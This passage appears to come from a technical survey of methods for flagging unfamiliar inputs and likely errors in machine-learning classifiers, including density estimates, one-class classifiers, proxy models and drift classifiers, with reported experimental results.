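Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a point that differs from the average by 2 in only the first coordinate is at Mahalanobis distance 1, while a point that differs by 2 in only the second is at distance 4. Stretching or rotating the coordinates does not change D, which partly answers the coordinate objection, but nonlinear changes such as replacing x with x⁴ still affect it. Many versions compute a separate average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one.

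A Gaussian mixture describes the data with several bell-shaped clusters. Its density is

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + ... + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K),

where N is a Gaussian density, each cluster has its own centre and covariance, and the weights π sum to 1. With one cluster, the mixture ranks inputs exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. With one equally weighted cluster of the same width on every training point, it is a KDE. Between these extremes, the number of clusters determines how closely the density follows individual training points.

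### The applicability domain in materials science

Chemists and materials scientists call the set of inputs for which a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, argue that a useful model should come with reliable error estimates and an estimate of whether a new material lies outside the domain, but that few models have both. They built models for 33 properties, from the yield strength of steel to the critical temperature of superconductors, and used KDE for the domain estimates. The models' inputs are typically 25 numerical features of a material's composition, so the density estimate covers far fewer dimensions than it would in an image network.

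Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether low density goes with large errors. They fitted a KDE to the training features, after rescaling each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, and defined the dissimilarity of a new input x as

d = 1 − f(x) / (the highest density at any training point).

The score is 0 at the densest training point and 1 where the density is zero. The density is often zero because they used the Epanechnikov kernel, a bump that ends one bandwidth from its centre. An input slightly beyond every bump therefore scores 1, the same as one extremely far away. They preferred KDE to a convex hull because a hull can enclose large empty regions, such as the middle of a ring of training points.

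The tests covered four materials data sets, one artificial data set and four types of model. Schultz and colleagues used random test cases, but they also divided the data into clusters and left whole clusters out of training, so that many test cases would be unlike the training data. All the models performed regression, so an error was the difference between the predicted and actual values. A prediction counted as good if its error was smaller than the property's mean absolute deviation, which is roughly the error from always guessing the average.

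Low dissimilarity went with good predictions in all 20 combinations of data and model, but the strength of the link varied widely. Schultz and colleagues measured it by calculating the share of accepted predictions that were good, averaged over thresholds. For random forests that predicted how easily atoms diffuse through metals, 57 per cent of all predictions were good, and the average rose to 95 per cent when the density score was used to choose which predictions to accept. For support vector models of superconductors, it rose only from 62 to 70 per cent.

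The thresholds were less impressive. Schultz and colleagues chose each one to maximise F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are good against the share of good predictions that are accepted. In 7 of the 20 combinations, the chosen threshold accepted essentially every prediction. In the other 13, the threshold was 0.99 or higher. The useful distinction was therefore mostly whether an input had almost no density, and finer differences added little.

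The score was also better at finding terrible predictions than excellent ones. When Schultz and colleagues lowered the largest error allowed for a good prediction from 1 to 0.01 times the mean absolute deviation on the artificial data, the share of accepted predictions that were good fell from 93 to 19 per cent.

Averaging over many predictions made the pattern much clearer. Schultz and colleagues sorted the test cases into ten groups by dissimilarity and calculated each group's error. A threshold perfectly separated good groups from bad ones in 16 of the 20 combinations. Schultz and colleagues caution that choosing the groups and the threshold this way can overfit, and ten groups are very few data points.

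A KDE does not measure whether the model learned anything. When Schultz and colleagues shuffled the correct values among the training examples, the features stayed the same, but the model did worse than guessing the average at every level of dissimilarity. They also tested the effect of extra dimensions by increasing the number of features from 25 to as many as 1,000. F1 was about 0.09 lower with the larger sets than with 25 or 50 features. This loss was modest, but they expect thousands of irrelevant features to do more damage.

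These results support density as a warning for regression on tables of well-chosen features. It is less clear what they imply for classifiers, because in regression the correct value can keep moving away from the prediction as the input changes, whereas a classifier's correct answer stays correct until the input crosses a boundary between classes. The tests also included many dissimilar cases by design and compared density with a weak baseline, a rule that accepts everything.

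### Density inside an image classifier

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, stored the embeddings that the classifier Inception-ResNet-v2 computed for the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated the density around each test image by averaging its distances to the 200 nearest training images. Misclassified images were on average farther from their neighbours than correctly classified ones, even among training images.

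The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. ImageNet-V2 is a separately collected test set with the same classes, and ImageNet-C adds distortions that do not change what the images show.

| Score | ImageNet validation images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| Mean distance to neighbours | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.826 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.842 |

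Both distance scores were far better than chance but worse than softmax confidence on every set. The gap between mean distance and confidence shrank from 0.072 on the ordinary validation images to 0.022 on the distorted ones. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that many errors on ordinary images happen because the network cannot tell similar classes apart, not because the images lie in unusual parts of the embedding space. This fits the earlier argument that distance misses errors caused by overlapping classes. A small additional network that combined information about the neighbours with softmax confidence did better than any single score, with AUROCs between 0.845 and 0.862.

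Ramalho and Miranda also measured how well the scores separated correctly classified ImageNet images from images of classes the network did not know. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than softmax confidence on unknown ImageNet classes (0.835 against 0.818), but worse on photographs of house numbers (0.906 against 0.938).

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) found a similar pattern with a Gaussian mixture in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a DenseNet with an accuracy of 72.8 per cent and a Wide ResNet with 80.2 per cent, and fitted mixtures to the embeddings of the training images. Misclassified test images had a different distribution of densities from correctly classified ones, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ on a rank-based test. They then estimated density from the pixels with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts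 an image one pixel at a time. The p-value was 0.00009, although they describe the two distributions as almost indistinguishable. With thousands of test images, a test can give a tiny p-value even when the score is nearly useless for judging a single image.

Shao and colleagues therefore also compared how well the scores detected errors. The mixture did better than two more flexible density models fitted to the same embeddings. It performed about as well as calibrated softmax confidence (confidence rescaled to match observed accuracy) on the Wide ResNet, but not on the DenseNet. Their explanation is that the less accurate DenseNet was not overconfident, so its softmax confidence was a good guide. The two scores mostly ranked differently on foreign images. With house numbers as the foreign images, the mixture's AUROC for the DenseNet was 0.96, compared with 0.81 for calibrated confidence.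 The mixture's advantage was much smaller for the Wide ResNet, at 0.81 against 0.79.

In their appendix, Shao and colleagues tested whether low density causes errors by moving the embedding towards a denser region before the last layer classified it. If errors happened mainly because embeddings were far from the training data, this should have corrected many of them. It corrected some answers but made others wrong, and accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points at most. The nearest dense region can belong to the wrong class, so the experiment doesn't rule out that distance from the training data causes some errors. But it gives little support to the idea that low density is the main cause.

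### Surprise adequacy in software testing

Software engineers arrived at similar scores while looking for the most useful inputs for testing a neural network. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed choosing test inputs by how surprising they are compared with the training data. The embedding consists of the outputs of the units in a chosen layer, excluding units that hardly vary.

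Likelihood-based surprise is the negative log density from a Gaussian KDE. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues fit the KDE only to training inputs with the same predicted class as the new input. Distance-based surprise is the ratio a/b, where a is the distance from the new input to the nearest training input with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different predicted class. An input with a = 3 and b = 6 has a surprise of 0.5. If another class were closer, with b = 2, the surprise would be 1.5.

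Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise could identify adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Detectors based on surprise reached an AUROC of up to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. But each detector had learned from 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, so the results show how well surprise can distinguish adversarial images when examples of the attack are available. The test did not measure how well surprise finds ordinary mistakes without such examples.

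Later work found that the scores depend heavily on factors unrelated to the input. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point out that changing the layer in the original experiments could lower the AUROC for detecting unusual inputs from 0.99 to 0.82. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, the scores could also be highly sensitive to the randomness of training. Retraining the same network produces slightly different weights, and therefore different embeddings, even if the accuracy is about the same. They also found that comparing inputs with only a sample of the training data gave similar results with much less computation.

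The distance-based score seems better than the KDE-based score at finding errors. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), a replication study, cites earlier experiments in which the distance-based score predicted faults better. A plausible reason is that b reflects how close another class is, which a density estimate does not. In the rare cases where the KDE failed numerically, the replication study's software returned a surprise of 0. That may be acceptable when choosing test inputs, but in a warning system it could let through an input that the software had failed to score. Researchers still use these scores for comparison. *MetaSel* (2025), which proposes a way to select test inputs for fine-tuned networks, includes both scores and a version based on Mahalanobis distance in its experiments.

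### An embedding from a separate model

The embedding can come from a network other than the monitored classifier, as in Embedding Density, the method described in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025). Its strongest results use DINOv2, the general-purpose network from the blood-cell experiments, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The method stores the DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and finds the ones nearest to each new image's embedding. It accepts the classifier's answer if at least N training images lie within a distance L of the new image, or equivalently, if the distance to the N-th nearest neighbour is at most L.

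The score does not depend on the classifier, so an image has the same distances for two classifiers trained on ImageNet even if only one of them misclassifies it. The method can instead detect images that are difficult for most classifiers trained on the same data.

Kazanskii and Kasianov tested six classifiers on ImageNet-V2 and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For each classifier they calculated the accuracy of the accepted answers at coverages from 10 to 100 per cent. DeiT-Base, one of the more accurate classifiers, was right on 70 per cent of the ImageNet-V2 test images, and its accepted answers were about 83 per cent accurate when averaged over these coverages. On ObjectNet the figures were 27 and 43 per cent, so on average most of the accepted answers were still wrong. The ObjectNet results also varied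 greatly between groups of classes.

The choice of embedding made a large difference. On ImageNet-V2, DINOv2 achieved 45 per cent of the largest possible gain in accuracy for DeiT-Base. An embedding from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet's labels, achieved only 19 per cent, although it has 1,000 coordinates to DINOv2's 768. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute most of DINOv2's advantage to its broader training data. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, has the same number of coordinates but was trained only on ImageNet images, and it did consistently worse.

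Kazanskii and Kasianov tuned N and L on labelled images from outside the original training set, although they say that the method works "without additional supervision or retraining". They used three quarters of ImageNet-V2 for tuning and the remaining quarter for the ImageNet-V2 results. An engineer who tuned the method the same way would need correct labels for some shifted images. ObjectNet is the fairer test because it was not used for tuning. The accuracy gains are averages over many values of L, so the labels affected them only through N, but a working system would also have to choose a single value of L.

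The accuracy tests did not include softmax confidence, so they do not show whether Embedding Density detects errors better than the classifier's own output. A separate test of how well several scores tell data sets apart included ODIN, which adjusts softmax confidence with two settings. For the ResNet-101 classifier, the best settings turned both adjustments off, so ODIN was identical to plain softmax confidence. It had an AUROC of 0.62 for separating ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet and 0.89 for separating ObjectNet from ImageNet, compared with 0.59 and 0.85 for Embedding Density.

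Embedding Density barely separated ImageNet-V2 images from ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.59. It still raised the accuracy of the accepted answers on ImageNet-V2 considerably, so it must have been ranking the images within that set by difficulty.

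## One-class classifiers

A density estimate covers the whole embedding, but an alarm depends only on whether the estimated density at an input is above or below a threshold. One-class classifiers learn the boundary directly. An engineer fits one to the training inputs, without examples of unfamiliar inputs, and it then labels each new input as inside or outside the region the training inputs occupy.

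### Support vector methods

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looked for a simple region that new inputs from the training distribution would rarely fall outside. The user sets the largest acceptable probability of falling outside, ν (nu), in advance. Their method is the one-class support vector machine. It maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a space with more dimensions, then looks for a flat surface that separates the mapped training points from the origin, as far from the origin as possible:

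minimise ½‖w‖² + (ξ₁ + ... + ξₙ)/(νn) − ρ,

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point.

The vector w sets the direction of the surface, and ρ sets the threshold. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training point falls on the wrong side, so the second term is a penalty for leaving points out. The software never has to compute φ, because the solution depends only on a kernel k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), which can be the same Gaussian bump as in a KDE. The finished detector accepts x if

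g(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + ... + αₙk(xₙ, x) ≥ ρ.

The weights α sum to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). These two constraints explain the effect of ν. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.02, so at least 50 points must have nonzero weight. The solution gives every point strictly outside the boundary the full 0.02, so at most 50 points can be outside. A typical result might have 45 points outside, which have 0.90 of the total weight, and 10 points exactly on the boundary, which share the other 0.10. These 55 points are the support vectors, and the detector doesn't need to store the remaining 945, which have no weight.

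With plenty of data, about 5 per cent of new inputs from the same distribution should also fall outside the boundary. With little data and a narrow kernel, the share can be much higher. Neither figure indicates how accurate the monitored classifier is. If the classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs and its errors are unrelated to the boundary, only two or three of every 50 flagged answers will be wrong.

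Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004) present in *Support Vector Data Description*, encloses the data in a sphere instead. In the notation of Chang, Lee and Lin, it finds a centre a and a radius R that

minimise R² + C(ξ₁ + ... + ξₙ),

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

It rejects a new input if ‖φ(x) − a‖² is greater than R². C is the price of leaving a point out.

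Without the mapping φ, a sphere describes the data crudely. The smallest interval that holds training points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 runs from 0 to 10, so it accepts a point at 6, even though the nearest training points are 4 away. A Gaussian kernel lets the boundary bend around separate clusters. It also makes SVDD equivalent to the one-class support vector machine when C = 1/(νn), or 0.02 in the example above. The squared distance from x to the centre is k(x, x) − 2g(x) + ‖a‖². Because k(x, x) is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance exceeds R² exactly when g(x) falls below a threshold.

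### The boundary as a density contour

If ν is 1, each of the n weights is at most 1/n, so they must all equal 1/n to sum to 1. The score g(x) is then a KDE, apart from a constant factor. At smaller values of ν, g can look quite different from a KDE. For training points at 0, 1 and 2, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and ν = 0.3, the two outer points each get a weight of one half and the middle point gets zero. The score is 0.568 at both ends and 0.607 in the middle, so the detector accepts the interval from 0 to 2. The score is only 7 per cent higher in the middle than at the ends, while a KDE with the same kernel is 27 per cent higher.

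The ideal boundary is a contour of the density. The smallest-volume region containing 95 per cent of the probability is the set of points where the density exceeds some level, called a level set. Finding this region directly avoids estimating how the density varies far from the contour, and the detector needs only the support vectors.

The drawback is a less informative score. An engineer who wants to rank accepted answers from most to least familiar needs scores that differ within the region, but in the three-point example they are nearly equal. Changing ν also requires refitting the detector.

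A boundary also depends on the choice of coordinates, because volume does. In the earlier brightness example, where the density was 2x, the smallest region containing 95 per cent of the images leaves out those with brightness below 0.22. If the laboratory stores x⁴ instead of x, the smallest such region leaves out those with brightness above 0.97.

Choosing how tightly to draw the boundary is also hard. Tax and Duin (2001) point out that a one-class classifier has examples on only one side of its boundary, so the data give little guidance on how closely to fit it in each direction. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, they scatter artificial outliers evenly around the data and use the share that the detector accepts to estimate how much empty space the boundary encloses. This helps to find a compact region, but artificial outliers carry no information about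 where the monitored classifier goes wrong.

### Isolation forests, Deep SVDD and reconstruction error

An isolation forest finds unusual inputs by splitting the training data at random, without a kernel or a distance. The software takes a random sample of training points, picks a coordinate at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting the parts until each point is alone. These splits form a tree, and the software builds many trees. Unusual points tend to be alone after fewer splits. With training points at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the point at 10 is alone after 1.2 splits on average, and the point at 1 after 2.9. The software runs a new input through the same trees and gives a warning if the average number of splits is low. But all the splits lie within the range of the training data, so an input at 1,000 follows the same path as one at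 10.

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed mapping φ with a neural network and trains it to map every training input close to a chosen centre c. It minimises the average squared distance ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖², plus a penalty on large weights, and scores a new input by the distance of its output from c. Training can collapse, meaning that the network gives the same output for every input. For example, if the output is wx + b and c is 2, setting w = 0 and b = 2 puts every training input exactly on the centre and makes the distance term zero, but it also puts every unfamiliar input there, so the detector never raises an alarm. Developers prevent the simplest forms of collapse, but not all, by fixing c in advance at a point other than zero and removing constants such as b, so that a network with all its weights at zero would miss the centre. They also avoid activation functions that level off at a nonzero value,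 because a unit stuck at that value acts as a constant.

An autoencoder provides a boundary through its reconstruction error, the squared difference between an input and the autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. The engineer trains it on the classifier's training inputs and flags new inputs whose error exceeds, for example, that of 95 per cent of held-out familiar inputs. This assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, which is not always true. If the training points are near zero and each has two equal coordinates, an autoencoder can learn to store one coordinate and output it twice. It will then rebuild the distant point (30, 30) perfectly. A familiar image with a lot of fine detail can also have a large error, even if it is easy to classify.

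### One boundary or one per class

A single boundary around all the training data can exclude a rare class entirely. Suppose 960 of 1,000 training cells are neutrophils and 40 are basophils. With ν = 0.05, up to 50 points may fall outside the boundary, which could include every basophil. A separate boundary for each class, with the same ν, could leave out at most 48 neutrophils and 2 basophils. Separate boundaries also let the detector compare an input with its predicted class, so it can flag an input that resembles another class.

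In *SENA* (2023), Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues build one monitor per class from the embeddings in the network's second-to-last layer. For each class, they fit a KDE to the training images that the classifier labels correctly and keep the densest tenth as representatives, which removes stray examples and saves memory. They then measure the distances between representatives, and from the representatives to the misclassified training images.

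The two sets of distances usually overlap, and SENA places its threshold at the mean of the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation. If those distances were 4, 5 and 6, the threshold would be about 5.8. SENA averages a new image's distances to the representatives of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the average exceeds that class's threshold.

Ferreira and colleagues describe SENA as a one-class monitor, but it uses the classifier's errors on the training inputs as well as the inputs themselves. The errors it learns from differ from the ones it has to catch. If the classifier mistakes a lymphocyte for a neutrophil during training, SENA uses that image to set the lymphocyte threshold. When the classifier makes the same mistake in use, SENA checks the image against the neutrophil threshold, which was set without such lymphocytes.

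A box is an even simpler boundary. An earlier monitor, outside-the-box, groups each class's training embeddings into clusters and draws a box around each cluster using the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. It raises an alarm if a new embedding falls outside every box for the predicted class. Several small boxes are better than one large box, which would enclose a lot of empty space if the data lay along a diagonal.

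*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns this yes-or-no test into a graded score. One version counts the coordinates outside their limits, and another adds up how far outside they fall. For a box with limits of 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 1, an input at (2.5, 2, 1.4) exceeds two of the limits, by 0.5 and 0.4, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.9. The method uses the lowest score over all the boxes for the predicted class. By default, the number of boxes for each class is about the square root of its number of training images, or 70 for a class with 5,000 images.

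Another version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the classifier's softmax probabilities. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 2 and 7, the combined score is 4. The score therefore tends to be higher when the classifier is unsure, because classes that fit the input badly also count. This version is no longer independent of the classifier's output.

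### Tests on wrong answers

Ferreira and colleagues tested how well SENA and the outside-the-box monitor detected wrong answers. An alarm counted as correct only if the classifier had mislabelled the image, whether or not the image was familiar. They ran 38 experiments with classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, house numbers and handwritten digits. Each experiment mixed ordinary test images with images from new classes, altered versions of the test images, or adversarial examples.

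They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between alarms and errors. It is 1 if the alarms match the errors exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The perfect detector of shifted inputs in the earlier example, which caught 60 per cent of the errors, would have an MCC of 0.33. The table shows their average results for each kind of experiment. Energy is a score that combines the classifier's raw scores for all classes.

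| Monitor | New classes | Altered images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-box | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| SENA | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Both boundary monitors did best on new classes, where every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong. They did worse on altered images, partly because they rejected many correct answers. Results also varied widely within these averages. SENA's MCC was 0.67 on pixelated house numbers but only 0.27 on rotated ones, and energy did better than SENA on five of the eight kinds of altered house numbers.

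The comparison with softmax confidence is less decisive than it appears in the table. Ferreira and colleagues chose the thresholds for confidence and energy on the training images to avoid using test data. This is realistic, but a classifier is usually much more accurate and confident on its training images than on new ones, so these thresholds may have been poor. MCC measures a score's performance at a single threshold, so confidence might still have ranked the errors well.

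In the CIFAR-10 training data, some misclassified images were closer to the representatives of their class than some correctly classified images were to each other, so no distance threshold can separate such errors from correct answers. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that flagging embeddings unlike those of correct answers is not enough to find errors, even on familiar images.

### Tests on foreign inputs only

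Yahiaoui and colleagues measured only OOD detection. They used images from other collections as the positive cases and credited a detector for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier had mislabelled it. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, their count score had an AUROC of 0.88 on very different images, such as textures and handwritten digits, compared with 0.78 for softmax confidence. On images that resembled the training set more closely, confidence did better, with 0.80 compared with 0.77 for the count score.

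Their tests of different layers suggest why the boxes lost their advantage. With boxes for only the second-to-last layer, the AUROC was 0.83 for the very different images and 0.80 for the similar ones. Adding boxes for the last three convolutional layers raised the first figure to 0.90 but lowered the second to 0.77. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to low-level features such as edges and textures, which similar image collections share. Boxes that are better at detecting unfamiliar textures may therefore be no better at detecting confusions between similar classes.

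Tests on tabular data also leave open whether one-class classifiers can predict another classifier's errors. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a one-class classifier that needs no training. Its score combines an input's distance from the average training input with how unusual the input vector's length is. On 100 small data sets, it had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, but the task was to recognise inputs from outside the familiar class, and there was no second classifier whose errors it could predict. The materials-science experiments of Schultz and colleagues come closer to testing error prediction on tabular data, but they used density estimates and regression models.

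Fu and colleagues also tested their method on backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives a wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern, such as a certain pair of sunglasses. Using ten clean images per class, the method separated images with the pattern from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.55 for softmax confidence. A boundary can therefore help when the classifier is confidently wrong, if the cause of the error detectably changes the embedding. However, the test measured detection of altered images rather than wrong answers, and the attacks were deliberate, so the result may not carry over to ordinary mistakes.

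### Predicting failures in driving

SelfOracle (Stocco et al., 2020) applies reconstruction error to self-driving software. It trains autoencoders on camera images from normal driving and fits a probability distribution to their reconstruction errors. The engineer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the distribution gives the matching error threshold. SelfOracle can also combine the errors of successive frames, so a single odd frame need not trigger an alarm.

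Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with neural networks that steered a car. They measured how well it predicted misbehaviours, such as leaving the road, rather than just whether it detected unfamiliar frames. It predicted 77 per cent of the misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead. However, the networks chose steering angles instead of classes, and a misbehaviour can result from many small steering errors in a row. The researchers also provoked the failures by adding unfamiliar conditions such as rain and fog. An autoencoder has a good chance of detecting those conditions, but it might detect nothing unusual before a car leaves the road on a clear day.

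## Proxy models, drift classifiers and error predictors

Engineers can also train auxiliary models and run them alongside the monitored classifier. A proxy model does the same task as the classifier, so engineers can check whether the two give an input the same label. A drift classifier learns to tell reference data from newly arrived data, so its output indicates whether the input is more typical of the new data than of the reference data. An error predictor learns from labelled examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers to estimate whether the current answer is wrong.

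In the blood-cell laboratory, a proxy would be a second classifier of cell types. A drift classifier would predict which of the two scanners produced an image, without identifying the cell types. To train an error predictor, the laboratory would need images with known labels, because only these show where the classifier goes wrong.

### What disagreement reveals

If two models give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong. But they can also agree on a wrong label, so disagreement is a less useful warning the more errors the models share.

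Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 cells into two types and gets 100 of them wrong. The table shows how its errors might overlap with those of four proxies. Disagreement between the classifier and a proxy flags the cells that only one of them gets wrong.

| Proxy | Both right | Only classifier wrong | Only proxy wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
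| Equally accurate, mostly shared errors | 860 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| More accurate | 890 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Exact copy | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Disagreement catches 90 of the classifier's 100 errors if the two models' errors are independent, but only 40 if most of the errors are shared. In both cases, half of the flags are false alarms. This always happens in a two-class task when the models are equally accurate, because both models have the same number of unshared errors. Most flags mark real errors only if the proxy is more accurate than the classifier, and then the laboratory would make fewer mistakes by using the proxy's labels instead. It might still keep the classifier if, for example, regulators had approved only that one.

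With more than two classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree. If one labels a lymphocyte as a neutrophil and the other labels it as a basophil, their disagreement correctly flags an error even though the proxy is also wrong. Most of a proxy's flags can therefore be correct even if it is not the more accurate classifier.

Independent errors are unlikely in practice. In a region where the classes overlap and 60 per cent of the cells are neutrophils, two good models will both classify every cell as a neutrophil and be wrong on the same 40 per cent. Two models trained on the same images also have the same gaps in their training data, and they may extrapolate into those gaps in the same way, particularly if they have similar designs.

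A proxy's probabilities can be informative even when its label agrees with the classifier's. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) trained three proxies on the same features and labels as the monitored classifier: a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees. From each proxy they took the highest class probability and the gap between the two highest. Suppose the classifier and all three proxies predicted "neutrophil", but each proxy gave that class a probability of about 0.5 and another class nearly as much. Comparing the labels would flag nothing, but the small gaps would show that the cell was hard to classify.

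### A check model trained to disagree

Two models may agree on an input only because their designs are similar, even though a different model that fits the data equally well would give another answer. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, search for such a model, which they call a check model. Their method needs labelled inputs from the original domain and unlabelled inputs from the new one, such as a batch of images from the second scanner.

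The check model has an encoder, which produces an embedding, and a predictor, which turns the embedding into a label. It counts as plausible if it classifies the original inputs well and gives the two domains similar distributions of embeddings. Chuang and colleagues measure its implausibility as

I = (error on the original domain) + α × (difference between the two distributions of embeddings),

where α sets the weight of the second term. They first train the check model to make I small. They then continue training to maximise

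(disagreement with the monitored classifier on the new domain) − λ × I.

The constant λ, set to 50 in the image experiments, keeps the check model from contradicting the classifier on every input. After training, the method flags each new input that the two models label differently.

The rate at which the classifier and the check model disagree on the new domain can differ from the classifier's error rate by at most the check model's own error rate. This is because whenever the classifier is wrong, the check model either disagrees with it or is wrong too, and whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 per cent of the new inputs and the check model is wrong on at most 5 per cent, the classifier is wrong on between 25 and 35 per cent. However, without labels from the new domain, nobody knows the check model's error rate either, so Chuang and colleagues have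 to assume that some model of this kind performs well there.

Matching the embeddings of the two domains does not guarantee this. A flexible enough encoder could place the new lymphocytes on top of the old neutrophils and the new neutrophils on top of the old lymphocytes. If the two types were equally common, the distributions would match perfectly and the classifier would mislabel every new cell. Chuang and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example of this failure, in which restricting the encoder to linear maps prevents it. In their experiments, an encoder with too many layers could do considerably worse on the new domain than one with fewer.

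They tested error detection on digits and on photographs of objects, using ordinary classifiers and classifiers already adapted to the new domain. They report F1, which balances the share of flagged inputs that are errors against the share of errors that are flagged. A rule that flags every input provides a baseline for these scores. It catches all errors, and the share of its flags that are correct equals the classifier's error rate e, so its F1 is 2e/(1 + e). That is 0.18 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.67 at 50 per cent. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which this rule would match the lower of the two F1 scores.

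| Original and new domain | F1, ordinary classifier | F1, adapted classifier | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.985 | 0.980 | 96% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 0.908 | 0.885 | 79% |
| Online shop photographs to SLR photographs | 0.925 | 0.908 | 83% |
| Online shop photographs to webcam photographs | 0.938 | 0.928 | 87% |

Chuang and colleagues show the classifiers' error rates only in graphs, so the exact F1 score of the flag-everything rule is uncertain. If a classifier guessed at random among ten equally common digits, it would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, and the rule would have an F1 of 0.95. The check models scored higher than that for digits on coloured backgrounds. In the other three tests, the rule would match their scores only if the classifiers were wrong on about four fifths of inputs or more. The check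 models therefore seem to have found real errors, assuming that the F1 scores treat errors as the positive cases.

These results do not show whether the check model is better than softmax confidence at finding individual errors, because the F1 test did not include confidence. The method also needs a new check model for each new domain and enough unlabelled inputs to train it, so it cannot warn about the first image from a new scanner.

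### Drift classifiers and density ratios

To train a drift classifier, an engineer labels every reference input "old" and every recent input "new", regardless of content, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict these labels. If the two samples are the same size and nothing has changed, the drift classifier should be right about half the time on held-out inputs. If it is right nearly every time, the two sets of inputs hardly overlap.

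The output for a single input also gives a density ratio. Let c(x) be the estimated probability that an input x is new. With equal samples, the true share of new inputs among all inputs like x is p_new(x) / (p_new(x) + p_ref(x)), where p_new and p_ref are the densities of the new and reference data. Dividing c by 1 − c therefore leaves p_new(x)/p_ref(x). If the samples have different sizes, n_new and n_ref, the formula needs a correction:

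p_new(x) / p_ref(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (n_ref / n_new).

For the type of image that made up 1 per cent of the training data and 10 per cent of the images in use, a perfect drift classifier trained on equal samples would give a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, and the density ratio would be 10. Under the abstention rule described earlier, with a limit of 2, the model would label one in five of these images. The engineer doesn't have to estimate either density separately, and the ratio avoids the coordinate objection. The new data also supply the unusual inputs, so the engineer doesn't have to guess what they look like.

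Inputs can have a high ratio even when the training set contains many examples like them. If neutrophils rise from 20 to 60 per cent of the cells, their ratio is 3. But a training set of 100,000 cells would contain 20,000 neutrophils, so the classifier may classify them very well. A KDE fitted to the training data would assign them a high density.

A drift classifier can also separate old and new images so well that it gives little help in finding which new images are misclassified. If the new scanner slightly changes the background colour of every image, c will be close to 1 for all the new images. The estimated ratios will then all be very large, and the small differences between them may be mostly noise. The drift classifier is then the perfect detector of shifted inputs discussed earlier, which finds errors only to the extent that the monitored classifier is less accurate on the new images.

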